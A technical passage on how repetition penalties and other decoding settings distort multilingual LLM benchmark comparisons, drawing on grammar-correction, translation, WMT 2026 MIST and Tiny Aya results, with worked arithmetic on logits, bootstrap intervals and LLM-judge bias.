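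CTRL's repetition penalty divides the logits of repeated tokens, which raises any that are negative. Dividing −10 by 1.2 gives −8.3, so the repeated token becomes more likely. In *fix repetition penalty error in modeling_utils.py*, a change to the Transformers code, patrickvonplaten (2019) found that CTRL's logits were mostly positive but GPT-2's were mostly negative. The change multiplies negative logits by the penalty instead.

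### One value of r, different effects

Suppose a translation needs a word that has already occurred, and that word has a logit of 10. The best unseen alternative has a logit of 9.5. A repetition penalty of r = 1.05 lowers the needed word's logit to 9.52, so greedy decoding still picks it. With r = 1.08, the logit falls to 9.26, and greedy decoding picks the alternative.

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The needed word is then at 20 and its rival at 19.5. But r = 1.05 now lowers the needed word to 19.05, so the rival scores higher.

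When both logits are positive, a token that has already appeared, with logit z, scores higher than an unseen token with logit u only if the repetition penalty r is less than z/u. In each row of this table, the needed word is 1.65 times as probable as its rival before the penalty.

| Needed word | Unseen rival | The needed word wins if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.053 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 1.026 |
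| 30 | 29.5 | 1.017 |

Training doesn't fix the general level of the logits, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same if every logit shifts by the same amount. Two models can therefore make identical predictions and still respond differently to r = 1.05. A presence penalty doesn't have this problem, because subtracting 1.5 from a token's logit divides its odds by about 4.5 in every model.

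In the same Transformers discussion, patrickvonplaten generated about 500 tokens with each of several models and calculated the average factor by which the penalty reduced a token's probability.

| Model | r = 1.1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM (English and French) | 2 | 3 |
| CTRL | 4 | 31 |
| XLNet | 5 | 34 |
| GPT-2 | 1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

These are averages of ratios, so a few tokens with extreme logits could account for most of the GPT-2 figures. The models are also old, and we can't predict from the table how Qwen or Gemma will respond. The table does show that the penalty of 1.2 recommended for CTRL is mild for XLM and close to a ban on repetition for GPT-2.

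Another contributor proposed dividing the probabilities instead of the logits, which is equivalent to subtracting a constant from each penalized logit. That would have made the penalty comparable across models, but the common rule still scales the logits, so r = 1.05 penalizes repetition by different amounts in different models.

### Answer letters

The penalty never changes the order of two tokens that have both occurred, because the higher logit stays higher after the division or multiplication. If all four answer letters are in the prompt, the letter with the highest logit still ranks above the other three, but a token that hasn't occurred can overtake it.

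In the insect question from Belebele, the four answer letters had probabilities of 0.31, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.05. Suppose the top logit is 20 and the model gives a probability of 0.20 to "Based", which would start an explanation and doesn't occur in the prompt.

| Token | Probability | Logit | Logit with r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | 0.31 | 20.00 | 19.05 |
| C | 0.22 | 19.66 | 18.72 |
| A | 0.10 | 18.87 | 17.97 |
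| D | 0.05 | 18.18 | 17.31 |
| Based | 0.20 | 19.56 | 19.56 |

Greedy decoding writes "B" without the penalty but begins its reply with "Based" when the penalty is applied. The score then depends on whether the model reaches an answer letter before the length limit and whether the parser finds that letter.

Few-shot examples can also change how the answer letters rank. In Llama 3.1's tokenizer, the "C" that labels an option and the "C" that follows "Answer:" and a space are different tokens. The second appears in the prompt only if the answer to one of the examples is C (or if the same token appears elsewhere). If the answers to the five examples are A, B, B, D and A, the penalty lowers the scores of A, B and D but not C. In the table above, C would then keep its 19.66 and beat B's 19.05, so the model would give a wrong answer.

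If the answers to five examples are random, they include all four letters only 23% of the time (240 of 1,024 combinations). A tester who generates answers with a repetition penalty on will therefore usually favour at least one letter by accident. Log-probability scoring avoids the problem as long as the harness reads the model's own probabilities, before any penalty.

### Grammar correction in three languages

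Staruch and Graliński (2026) ran the most thorough test of the penalty on a task that repeats its input. In *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, they had three instruction-tuned models correct sentences in English, German and Ukrainian. The models were Qwen3-4B and Gemma2-9B, which are small, and EuroLLM-22B. The test sets have between 2,300 and 4,500 examples per language.

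They ran each model in three versions:

- the released model with a detailed prompt
- a version fine-tuned for grammar correction, with the same prompt
- a version fine-tuned without any instructions, which received only the text to correct

All runs used greedy decoding in vLLM, with nine values of r from 0.90 to 1.10.

Precision is the share of a model's corrections that are right, and recall is the share of the errors that it corrects. A higher r makes the words of the source less likely, so the model changes more of them. It should correct more errors but also alter more words that were already correct. These are the English results for the released models, with precision before the slash and recall after it.

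| Model | r = 0.90 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8 / 62.7 | 50.9 / 64.4 | 46.5 / 65.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 48.4 / 68.4 | 45.4 / 69.4 | 40.4 / 68.3 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 57.4 / 59.0 | 51.5 / 67.1 | 23.3 / 63.4 |

Precision fell in all three models as r rose, but recall gained little or nothing above r = 1.0. An English example shows why precision fell. The source sentence compares "the criminal life to the life of the hard working person". With r = 1.1, the model (the paper doesn't name it for this example) changed the first "life" to "lifestyle" and the second to "that". Neither "life" was an error, but the penalty made the word less likely because it had already occurred in the prompt.

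The study's main score is F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. In all 27 combinations of model, version and language, the best value of r was below 1.0. Values below 1.0 reward repetition and so encourage the models to copy.

This result is partly due to the choice of score, which favors precision, and a lower r improves precision. But F1, which weights precision and recall equally, also rises for Qwen3-4B in English, from 56.8 at r = 1.00 to 57.9 at r = 0.90. On a fourth test, CoNLL-2014, the best r for two of the fine-tuned models was exactly 1.0.

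The released models gained between 1.2 and 7.2 points of F0.5 at their best r, and the fine-tuned ones gained at most 1.1. On Ukrainian, the released EuroLLM gained 7.2 points, Qwen 4.0 and Gemma 3.4. In seven of the nine cases with released models, the best r was 0.90, the lowest tested, so the true optimum may be lower.

The effect of a modest penalty that a tester leaves on matters more for comparing models. The table gives F0.5 for the released models at r = 1.00 and r = 1.05.

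| Model | English | German | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 → 51.4 | 47.6 → 45.3 | 32.4 → 28.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 48.8 → 46.4 | 49.5 → 46.9 | 28.7 → 26.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 54.0 → 42.0 | 51.3 → 44.9 | 35.6 → 27.8 |

EuroLLM leads in all three languages without a penalty. With r = 1.05, it comes last in English and German and second in Ukrainian. Its lead over Qwen in English is narrow, and even r = 1.01 reverses it (52.2 to 52.8). That 0.6-point difference is too small to rely on, but the 9-point deficit at r = 1.05 is large enough.

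The two small models rank in the same order at all nine values of r, but the gap between them changes. On Ukrainian, Qwen leads Gemma by 4.2 points at r = 0.90 and by 0.4 at r = 1.10.

Larger logits in EuroLLM would explain its steep losses, but the study doesn't report any logits. Staruch and Graliński suggest a similar explanation for their fine-tuned models, whose scores change more abruptly with r than those of the released models. Fine-tuning may have changed the size or spread of the logits. If so, even a base model and its instruction-tuned version may need different values of r for the same effect.

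### From correcting to translating

Translation repeats much less of its input than grammar correction does. An English source and its Khmer translation share little besides names, numbers and some punctuation, so the results above probably overstate how much a repetition penalty harms zero-shot translation. The advice to use values below 1.0 also doesn't apply to translation, because rewarding tokens from the source could encourage a model to leave English words untranslated.

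A repetition penalty of 1.05 will rarely stop a model from copying a name or number it is confident about, unless the model's logits are very large. If a model copies a digit with a probability of 0.999 and only one other token competes with it, the two logits differ by 6.9. If the digit's logit is 20, the penalty r must exceed 1.53 before the other token becomes more likely. At a logit of 100, the threshold falls to 1.07.

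The penalty is most likely to change a word when the model gives several candidates similar probabilities, which happens often when a small model writes in a language it has learned poorly. Common function words are an obvious case, because a long sentence may need the same article or preposition three times, and after the first time the penalty favours words that haven't occurred yet. The model may then produce a clumsy synonym, a different construction or a word from another language. chrF lowers the score for all of these changes, including some that would hardly bother a reader.

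A repetition penalty is more likely to change the output in scripts that a tokenizer splits into many pieces, because the model makes more token choices per sentence. If the penalty changes 1% of those choices, a 30-token sentence has a 26% chance of at least one change, and the same sentence split into 90 tokens has a 60% chance.

Short pieces also recur in unrelated words. In the extreme case, a tokenizer falls back on single bytes. Every Burmese letter takes three bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, and the first byte is always the same. A model that writes Burmese this way has to repeat that byte for every letter, while the penalty favours tokens from scripts that haven't appeared. If two models were equally good at Burmese but had different tokenizers, the penalty would lower their scores by different amounts.

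The penalty can also affect where a translation ends. In many chat templates, the same token closes the user's message and ends the model's reply. Because that token is in the prompt, the penalty lowers its logit, and a model that would have stopped after the translation may add a note instead. The same can happen with a base model that should stop at a line break, because its prompt contains many line breaks. The penalty rule implies that this can happen, but how often it does would have to be measured for each model.

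### Few-shot examples in the target language

Few-shot examples complicate translation in a way that they don't complicate grammar correction. A zero-shot prompt for translating English into Portuguese contains few Portuguese articles and prepositions, so the penalty usually doesn't affect one until the model has used it once. Five example translations contain most of the common ones, so the penalty lowers their scores from the first word of the answer.

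The reference translation of the insect sentence is "Insetos foram os primeiros animais a irem para o ar". Five ordinary Portuguese sentences would probably contain "os", "a", "para" and "o", but not "insetos" or "irem". With logits around 20 and r = 1.05, the penalty divides the odds of the four short words by 2.6 relative to any unseen word, and it does not affect the logits of the rarer words.

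The penalty keeps the order of tokens that have all occurred, so adding examples doesn't always make the harm worse. If the prompt contained every plausible next word, greedy decoding would choose the same word with or without the penalty. The penalty does harm when a seen word competes with an unseen one. A handful of examples creates many such cases because it covers the common words and leaves out the rest.

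The number of examples and the repetition penalty interact, so a tester can't measure the effect of one while ignoring the other. If a model's score drops when the prompt goes from zero to five examples with r = 1.1, the cause may be the penalty rather than the examples themselves. Replacing English examples with examples in the target language helped models on multiple-choice tests, but here it would also penalize more of the words the answer needs.

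One result in the grammar correction study seems to contradict this. The fine-tuned models with the detailed prompt and those with no instructions responded to r in much the same way, and Staruch and Graliński conclude that the instruction tokens had limited influence. These are the English F0.5 scores.

| Fine-tuned model | Prompt, r = 1.00 → 1.05 | No prompt, r = 1.00 → 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6 → 63.3 | 69.1 → 64.8 |
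| Gemma2-9B | 74.3 → 69.3 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 72.3 → 59.9 | 72.6 → 61.9 |

The losses in the two columns differ by at most 1.7 points, which is fairly good evidence that a page of instructions does little extra damage. It is weaker evidence about examples, because the text to correct already contains nearly every word of the answer. Adding about 70 words of English instructions therefore hardly increases the number of needed words that are penalized. In translation, the source contains few words of the target language, and most of those in the prompt come from the examples.

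The two columns also come from separately trained models, so comparing them could hide small differences in how the models respond to instructions. The direct test would be to translate the same sentences with zero and five examples at several values of r, but none of the experiments described here did that.

### Measurements on translation

Few studies directly measure the penalty's effect on translation. Apart from a sweep with Qwen3-8B, which has its own section below, the closest is *Contrastive Token Learning with Similarity Decay for Repetition Suppression in Machine Translation* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It compares methods on 3,500 product titles translated from English into German, chosen because they tend to make models loop. One of the methods is the penalty from CTRL, but the paper doesn't state the value of r.

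They applied it to Qwen-7B, a general language model, and to NLLB-1.3B, a dedicated translation model. The last column shows the share of pairs of neighbouring tokens that are repeats.

| Model | BLEU | COMET | Repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-1.3B | 0.7 → 6.5 | 0.280 → 0.571 | 93.3 → 3.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 4.1 → 3.3 | 0.599 → 0.593 | 5.7 → 1.0 |

Qwen led by 3.4 BLEU points without the penalty and trailed by 3.2 with it. It stayed ahead on COMET, but its lead shrank from 0.319 to 0.022. The penalty greatly helped the other model, which had been looping on almost every title, and slightly harmed Qwen, which seldom looped.

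The right ranking depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to run both models with a penalty should compare them that way. The second ranking probably better reflects how well the models translate, because the loops hide what NLLB can do. Neither result is much evidence about good translations, because all four BLEU scores are very low. Qwen-7B reached 24 after ordinary fine-tuning for translation.

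Repeated words can be correct in product titles too. One title contains "shapewear" twice and "dress" three times, counting the plural. Dai and colleagues point out that suppressing repeats across the whole text can replace the later ones with other words and change the meaning. Ordinary news sentences repeat fewer content words, so the harm to Qwen might be smaller on FLORES.

The models' architectures may have contributed to the difference. NLLB processes the source in a separate encoder, and the penalty usually applies only to the text such a model has generated. Qwen receives the source as part of its prompt, so with the usual default, the penalty would also have applied to every brand name and model number in the English title.

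Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, used the same penalty against loops in mT5, a multilingual model that also has an encoder. Haussmann had fine-tuned two sizes of mT5 to describe tables in eight languages, four of them African. The models often looped, especially outside English. One Swahili output repeated "cha juu" until the sentence became incoherent.

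The penalty applied only to tokens the models had generated, so they could copy a figure from the table once without triggering it. The models still produced some needless repetition, such as "increased from 15 percent to 15 percent".

The translation and grammar results suggest that a penalty helps when a model loops often and the penalty doesn't apply to the source text, and hurts when a model rarely loops and the source is in the prompt, where the penalty does apply. Most small multilingual models receive the source in the prompt. How often they loop depends on the model and the language, so the same r may raise one model's Sesotho score and lower another's.

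### Loops that survive the penalty

The repetition penalty is limited even as a cure for loops. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that it ignores how often a token has occurred. A value high enough to stop a loop can make spaces and full stops so unlikely that the text becomes incoherent.

By the arithmetic in the earlier examples, a loop whose next token has a probability of 0.999 and a logit of 20 continues at any r up to 1.53, just as a confidently copied digit would. A needed word that is 1.65 times as probable as its rival falls behind at 1.026. Between those two values, the penalty damages ordinary sentences but doesn't stop an established loop. The penalty is mainly useful for stopping a loop from forming, while the repeated phrase is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

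A frequency penalty grows with each repeat, so it eventually breaks a loop. However, Ginart and colleagues found that with greedy decoding and a frequency penalty of 0.3, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen, repeated one token until the penalty became too high, then began repeating another. Their method penalises repeated sequences within a limited stretch of recent text instead of single tokens. With it, reasoning models could use greedy decoding without looping or losing ability, whereas the two standard penalties left loops in up to 4% of outputs or more.

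This method was developed for long reasoning, but it should suit translation reasonably well because correct translations seldom repeat sequences. Dai and colleagues found that only 0.43% of token pairs and 0.1% of token triples were repeats in FLORES's German reference translations.

Until someone tests such a method on small multilingual models, r = 1 remains the safest default for a translation test. If some models loop too much to be compared, a second run with a penalty is useful as long as the penalty covers only the output. The ordinary repetition-penalty setting in Transformers also covers the prompt, so the tester has to build the penalty separately and pass it the length of the prompt to ignore. Hugging Face gives an example in which a small English model continues "I'm not going to". The second sentence begins "I'll just have to go out" when the penalty covers the prompt, and "I'm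 going to have to go", which reuses the prompt's words, when it doesn't.

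## A repetition-penalty sweep at the WMT 2026 instruction task

A repetition penalty can also raise scores. It hurt grammar correction because a corrected sentence repeats most of the original, but an answer to an open question needs to copy little from the prompt, and the model can get stuck repeating itself. Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST*, compared Qwen3-8B with their fine-tuned version at five penalty values. Both models improved with a penalty, but the fine-tuned one improved almost twice as much.

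### The task and the two models

The comparison comes from the *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which invites teams to build systems with fewer than 10 billion parameters for three tasks: answering questions about a passage, summarising a document and answering open-ended questions. The comparison does not measure translation, although the previous edition of the shared task included it, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

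Sant and colleagues targeted the open-ended questions in ten languages: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. The organisers' sample questions range from which US president never married to what the model would change about Chinese middle schools, so an answer can be one sentence or a short essay. There are 100 prompts, each in all ten languages.

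The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters (here 15.3 million) and leaves the original 8.2 billion unchanged. The paper calls the original the base model, although it is already instruction-tuned. Both versions ran in non-thinking mode with greedy decoding and an output limit of 1,024 tokens. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, graded each reply from 1 to 5 without a reference answer.

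### Five penalties, one order

These are the average grades on the open-ended questions in the ten languages.

| Penalty | Original Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.400 | 3.510 | 0.110 |
| 1.02 | 3.485 | 3.679 | 0.194 |
| 1.05 | 3.533 | 3.805 | 0.272 |
| 1.08 | 3.596 | 3.876 | 0.280 |
| 1.10 | 3.600 | 3.828 | 0.228 |

When both models use the same repetition penalty, the fine-tuned model leads at every value, but its lead at 1.08 is two and a half times its lead without a penalty. Going from 1.00 to 1.08 raised the original model's grade by 0.196 and the fine-tuned model's by 0.366. The shared effect is the average gain, 0.281, and the interaction is the 0.085 by which each model's gain differs from that average.

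Perhaps the fine-tuned model loops more often, so the penalty helps it more. *PSK at WMT 2026 MIST* (Pulipaka, 2026), from another entrant in the same shared task, reports repetitive output from fine-tuned versions of Tiny Aya Global. Or fine-tuning may have enlarged the logits, which would make the same penalty stronger. Sant and colleagues published neither repeat rates nor logits, so the sweep doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The share of replies that reached 1,024 tokens at each penalty would be a good first check.

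### When the penalties don't match

Comparing different rows of the table gives very different leads for the fine-tuned model.

| | Original at 1.00 | Original at 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned at 1.00 | +0.110 | −0.086 |
| Fine-tuned at 1.08 | +0.476 | +0.280 |

The fine-tuned model scores 3.510 without a repetition penalty, below the original model's 3.596 with a penalty of 1.08. A settings file that supplies a penalty for only the original model could produce this result by accident. The opposite mismatch would make the gain from fine-tuning look more than four times as large as it does when neither model has a penalty.

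The five penalties can be paired in 25 ways, and the fine-tuned model scores higher in 22 of them. It scores lower only when it has no penalty and the original has one of 1.05 or more. The deficit of 0.086 is smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which is about ±0.15 at a penalty of 1.08. So this mismatch in penalties would hide the improvement, but the deficit wouldn't be good evidence that fine-tuning made the model worse.

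### The whole test favours the original

The team also ran both models on all 12,775 test prompts, which cover three tasks and 24 languages.

| Penalty | Original Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | Original model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.551 | 2.995 | 0.556 |
| 1.02 | 3.587 | 3.042 | 0.545 |
| 1.05 | 3.591 | 3.108 | 0.483 |
| 1.08 | 3.614 | 3.130 | 0.484 |
| 1.10 | 3.604 | 3.128 | 0.476 |

Here the original leads throughout, and no pairing of penalties reverses the order. The choice of tasks matters far more than the penalty.

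Most of the original model's lead comes from questions about a passage, which make up 68% of the prompts. At a penalty of 1.08, fine-tuning lowered the grade on these questions from 4.178 to 3.347 in the ten target languages and from 3.638 to 3.038 in the others. Weighted by the number of prompts, these losses account for about 0.47 of the 0.48 gap. Giving the three tasks equal weight would shrink the original model's lead to about 0.27.

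Judging from the averages, raising the repetition penalty from 1.00 to 1.08 improved the average grade on the 11,775 prompts outside the target group by about 0.05 points for the original model and 0.12 for the fine-tuned model. Nearly three quarters of these prompts are passage questions, where a penalty might lower grades because answers often reuse words from the passage. The paper doesn't break the sweep down by task, so gains on other prompts could hide a small loss on passage questions.

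### What the interval covers

For the target questions at 1.08, Sant and colleagues give the lead of 0.280 a 95% interval from +0.133 to +0.429. They computed it with a cluster bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. For each of the 100 prompts, take the difference between the two models' grades in each language and average the ten differences.
2. Draw 100 prompts at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
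3. Average the differences of the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat the draw 50,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the averages.

The bootstrap keeps the ten language versions of each prompt together because they are not independent. A question that suits one model in Czech will often suit it in Slovak too. If the differences for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3 between languages, the 1,000 pairs of replies would carry as much information as about 270 independent pairs, or 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3). A bootstrap that ignored the grouping would then give an interval about half as wide as it should be.

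The interval describes how the lead might change with a different set of 100 prompts. Every draw uses the same ten languages, the same judge, the same single fine-tuned model and a penalty of 1.08. The lead at a penalty of 1.00 is 0.110, which is outside the interval, but the interval applies only to the lead at 1.08.

The team published no interval for the other penalties. If the interval at 1.00 (no penalty) is as wide as the published one, it runs from about −0.04 to +0.26 and includes zero. A team that tested the same two models with the same prompts but no penalty would then have reported an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

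A bootstrap interval can include the uncertainty from choosing among these five penalties if each draw repeats the choice. The software would pick the best penalty for each model on the drawn prompts, then measure the lead on the prompts left out of the draw, about 37 of the 100 on average. This needs no new runs because the grades for all five penalties already exist. For a reader who doesn't know which penalty they will use, the range of leads in the table, 0.110 to 0.280, is more useful.

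### Choosing 1.08 on the test prompts

Sant and colleagues chose a repetition penalty of 1.08 because it gave the fine-tuned model its highest grade on the target questions, which were the official test prompts. They call the analysis "test-aware". The file that the organisers released on Hugging Face has no reference answers, so the team could only tune the penalty to Gemma's grades of the replies. The highest of five noisy grades is still likely to be a little too high.

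The sweep suggests that this error is small. The lead averages 0.250 at the neighbouring penalties, 1.05 and 1.10, so if 1.08 had no real advantage over them, the reported lead would be about 0.03 too large. Choosing 1.08 also did little harm to the original model, which scores only 0.004 higher at its best penalty, 1.10. With each model at its own best penalty, the lead is 0.276.

Both models needed the same five settings because a sweep of the fine-tuned Qwen alone could have exaggerated its lead. With the original model left at a penalty of 1.00, the lead would have been 0.476. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) describes a similar problem with claims that min-p sampling beats older methods. In one of the comparisons behind those claims, min-p had received about twice as many tuned settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain temperature sampling.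 When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the methods equal numbers of settings on arithmetic problems, min-p's advantage mostly disappeared.

Tuning on other data would still have been better, and the team had 2,384 held-out examples from the organisers' sample data that it used only for validation during training. Pulipaka set penalties of 1.05 for open questions and 1.03 for summaries after seeing repetition on a development set. That procedure is cleaner, but Pulipaka published no scores for other values, so readers can't see how much the choice mattered. The two teams also used different penalties, so the shared task ranks complete systems, including their decoding settings.

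The team also chose greedy decoding over beam search. In a pilot, they tried beam search with five beams, which keeps the five most probable partial replies at each step instead of one, but dropped it because some replies drifted into another language or script. The paper gives no scores or counts for the pilot, so it is unclear whether the drift affected both models equally. The published interval doesn't reflect this decision either.

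### What one judge can miss

Gemma's grades are the only evidence for the sweep, and Sant and colleagues did not check them against human ratings or a second judge. LLM judges can be inconsistent between languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models grade correct reference answers in up to about 20 languages per task, so a perfect judge would have given every answer a 5. GPT-4o's average grade ranged from 3.07 to 4.57 across tasks. Agreement between languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for full agreement), averaged about 0.3 across the models. Grades from 1 to 5 were mostly less consistent than yes-or-no verdicts.

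Much of this inconsistency cancels in the Qwen comparison, because both models answer the same prompts in the same languages. If Gemma scores Finnish answers more strictly than Spanish ones, it does so for both models. A bias towards one model's style would not cancel.

There is reason to suspect such a bias here because the judge, Gemma-4-31B, was grading a model that had learned partly from Gemma's own writing. Most of the fine-tuning data comes from a collection of translated instructions that Gemma helped to produce, as Sant, Luque and Escolano explain in *EuroAlpaca* (2026). Gemma rewrote 21.4% of the examples in each target language, then checked and edited machine translations of the rest.

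Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect by training small models on replies from different large models, then using the large models as judges. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, each judge's win rate for the Mistral 7B version trained on its own replies was on average 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that version. The effect was absent with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was larger for smaller student models and for models with a larger share of the judge's text in their training data.

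The effect is probably weaker for the fine-tuned Qwen, because Gemma fully rewrote only about 9% of Qwen's training rows. English is the only language whose training examples Gemma did not rewrite or edit, and the only one in which the fine-tuned model scored lower than the original (4.35 against 4.49). That fits preference leakage, but the original model also had the least room to improve in English. Leakage alone doesn't explain why the lead grew with the repetition penalty.

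A second test in the paper compares replies with reference answers from the Aya Evaluation Suite instead of using a judge. In the ten target languages, fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, from 16.7 to 27.6. Both models ran without a penalty, the setting with the smallest lead when Gemma was the judge. The result independently supports an improvement, but word overlap is a weak guide to whether a model follows instructions. In *EuroAlpaca*, fine-tuning four other small models on directly translated data raised their average ROUGE-L from 12.4 to 20.3 but lowered their accuracy on checkable instructions from 30.9% to 21.7%.

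The official evaluation used three language-model judges and a different measure, the share of replies that met set requirements. For the fine-tuned model, its ranking of the ten languages has a rank correlation of 0.95 with Gemma's, which makes erratic grading by Gemma less likely. But the official results include only the submitted system, not the original Qwen3-8B, so they can't confirm the lead or show how it changes with the penalty.

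Human ratings of a sample of replies at 1.00 and 1.08 would test both. Showing raters, or the judge, the two models' replies side by side may also work better than grading each reply separately. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study in which the kappa between people and language models was 0.49 for side-by-side comparisons and 0.31 for separate grades.

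## Tiny Aya against its rivals: checking a published comparison

The experiments so far mostly varied one setting at a time. A developer's report on a new model usually uses one fixed setup, so readers have to judge which gaps between models would remain under a different one. Cohere's March 2026 report on Tiny Aya is a good one to practise on because it is detailed and three of its authors (Kreutzer, Fadaee and Kocmi) had already helped write the "Déjà Vu" checklist for multilingual evaluation.

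Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya Global, the instruction-tuned version, with five open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. These are the average scores, with chrF for the two translation tests.

| Model | Global MMLU | INCLUDE | FLORES | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 44.9 ± 7.3 | 45.1 ± 11.1 | 43.5 ± 14.0 | 46.0 ± 10.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.3 ± 6.6 | 48.9 ± 9.6 | 38.9 ± 20.0 | 41.9 ± 13.2 |
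| Qwen3-4B | 49.3 ± 11.9 | 52.2 ± 11.2 | 30.5 ± 19.5 | 32.9 ± 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.8 ± 10.3 | 56.9 ± 11.6 | 36.1 ± 19.4 | 40.1 ± 14.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 46.8 ± 10.7 | 52.6 ± 10.5 | 32.0 ± 18.7 | 31.5 ± 15.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 37.2 ± 8.2 | 39.4 ± 10.1 | 16.8 ± 18.5 | 18.4 ± 17.7 |

The team claims that Tiny Aya has the best translation quality in this group, but only that it is within the range of its competitors on the multiple-choice tests.

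### The figures after the ± sign

The ± figures are standard deviations across languages, not error bars. On FLORES, Gemma's scores run from 1 in Amharic to 68 in Portuguese, and the 20.0 measures that spread. Ten times as many test sentences would make each language's score more precise but leave the spread about the same.

On mArenaHard, where GPT-4.1 grades answers to open-ended prompts, Tiny Aya averages 67.4 ± 6.1 and Qwen3.5-4B 76.7 ± 15.5. Salamanca and colleagues correctly label the ± figures as the spread across languages and use them to show how evenly a model serves its languages. But a small spread can also mean that a model is equally poor in every language. The lowest score in any language is easier to interpret. It is 49 for Tiny Aya, in Yoruba, and 23 for Qwen3.5-4B, in Shona.

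Reading the figures as error bars would also hide real differences. Tiny Aya leads Gemma by 4.1 points on WMT24++. If the two sets of 55 scores were independent samples, the standard error of that lead would be √((10.4² + 13.2²) / 55), or 2.3 points, and the lead would be less than two standard errors. But both models translated into the same 55 languages and varieties, and many languages are hard for both. A paired test removes that shared difficulty by working with the difference in each language:

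t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

The differences between the published scores have a standard deviation of 6.8, so the standard error is 0.9 and the lead is 4.4 standard errors.

### What the team disclosed

Salamanca and colleagues ran Global MMLU and INCLUDE in EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness with its default configuration. According to the harness's *Task Configuration Reference*, the defaults are no few-shot examples and a single space between question and answer, but the file for each test can override them. Contributors are supposed to raise a test's version number after a breaking change, so "default" is only precise together with a version, which Salamanca and colleagues don't give. They also don't state whether the harness used each model's chat template. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports such details briefly, naming version 0.4.11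 of the harness, giving the number of examples as zero, and including results with and without the chat template.

The team disclosed more about the generated answers. It used greedy decoding throughout and turned thinking off, so Qwen's warning about greedy decoding in thinking mode doesn't apply. It published its prompts for translation, mathematics and judging, and computed chrF with the default settings of sacrebleu, a standard scoring program. Both translation prompts forbid any text besides the translation. The team also added TranslateGemma to the comparison, using that model's documented input format.

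The team does not report the output limit, stop rules, repetition penalties or any trimming of the outputs. The translation templates contain no examples, which suggests zero-shot prompts, but the team does not state how many examples it used. The next table compares these choices with the effects from the earlier cases.

| Setting | Effect in an earlier case | In the Tiny Aya comparison |
|---|---|---|
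| Wording of answer options | 5.3-point gap between matched 1B models | Probably none, if the harness scored letters |
| Space before the letter | Gains of 0.1 to 2.5 points | Harness default includes the space |
| Position of examples | Qwen 7B lost 28 points, Llama 3 8B lost 1 | None with zero examples |
| One word of a translation template | BLOOM gained 11.5 BLEU, Llama 2 gained 0.8 | One published template per test |
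| Sampling at temperature 1 | Calculated loss of 15.5 points | Greedy decoding for all |
| Repetition penalty of 1.05, grammar correction | EuroLLM lost 12.0 points, Gemma 2 lost 2.4 | Unknown |
| Repetition penalty of 1.08, open questions | Lead grew from 0.110 to 0.280 on a five-point scale | Unknown |

The choice of greedy decoding probably didn't favour Cohere's model. Kreutzer and colleagues compared an older Cohere model, Aya Expanse 8B, with Qwen2.5 7B on mArenaHard at several temperatures. In Japanese, Qwen won by 10 points with greedy decoding and lost by 43 at temperature 1. Greedy decoding favoured Qwen more than temperature 1 did in all four languages of that experiment, though the Tiny Aya comparison involves different models.

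Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, instead gave each model family its own recommended translation settings, with a temperature of 1.0 for Gemma and 0.15 for Mistral. These settings are easy to copy, but they make Gemma's translations far more random than Mistral's. Greedy decoding avoids this difference, though Salamanca and colleagues don't state whether they turned off every penalty.

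### Global MMLU and INCLUDE

Tiny Aya trails Gemma by 0.4 points on Global MMLU. The 42 language versions share the same 14,000 or so questions, so they aren't 42 independent tests. If exactly one of the two models is right on 35% of the questions, the standard error of the gap in one language is √(0.35 / 14,000), or 0.5 points. Averaging over languages would reduce it to 0.08 if the errors were unrelated across languages, and leave it at 0.5 if every language repeated the same errors. Noise may or may not explain the gap, but this hardly matters in practice. The space before the answer letter alone can move a gap by more than 0.4 points, so the two models are effectively tied on this test.

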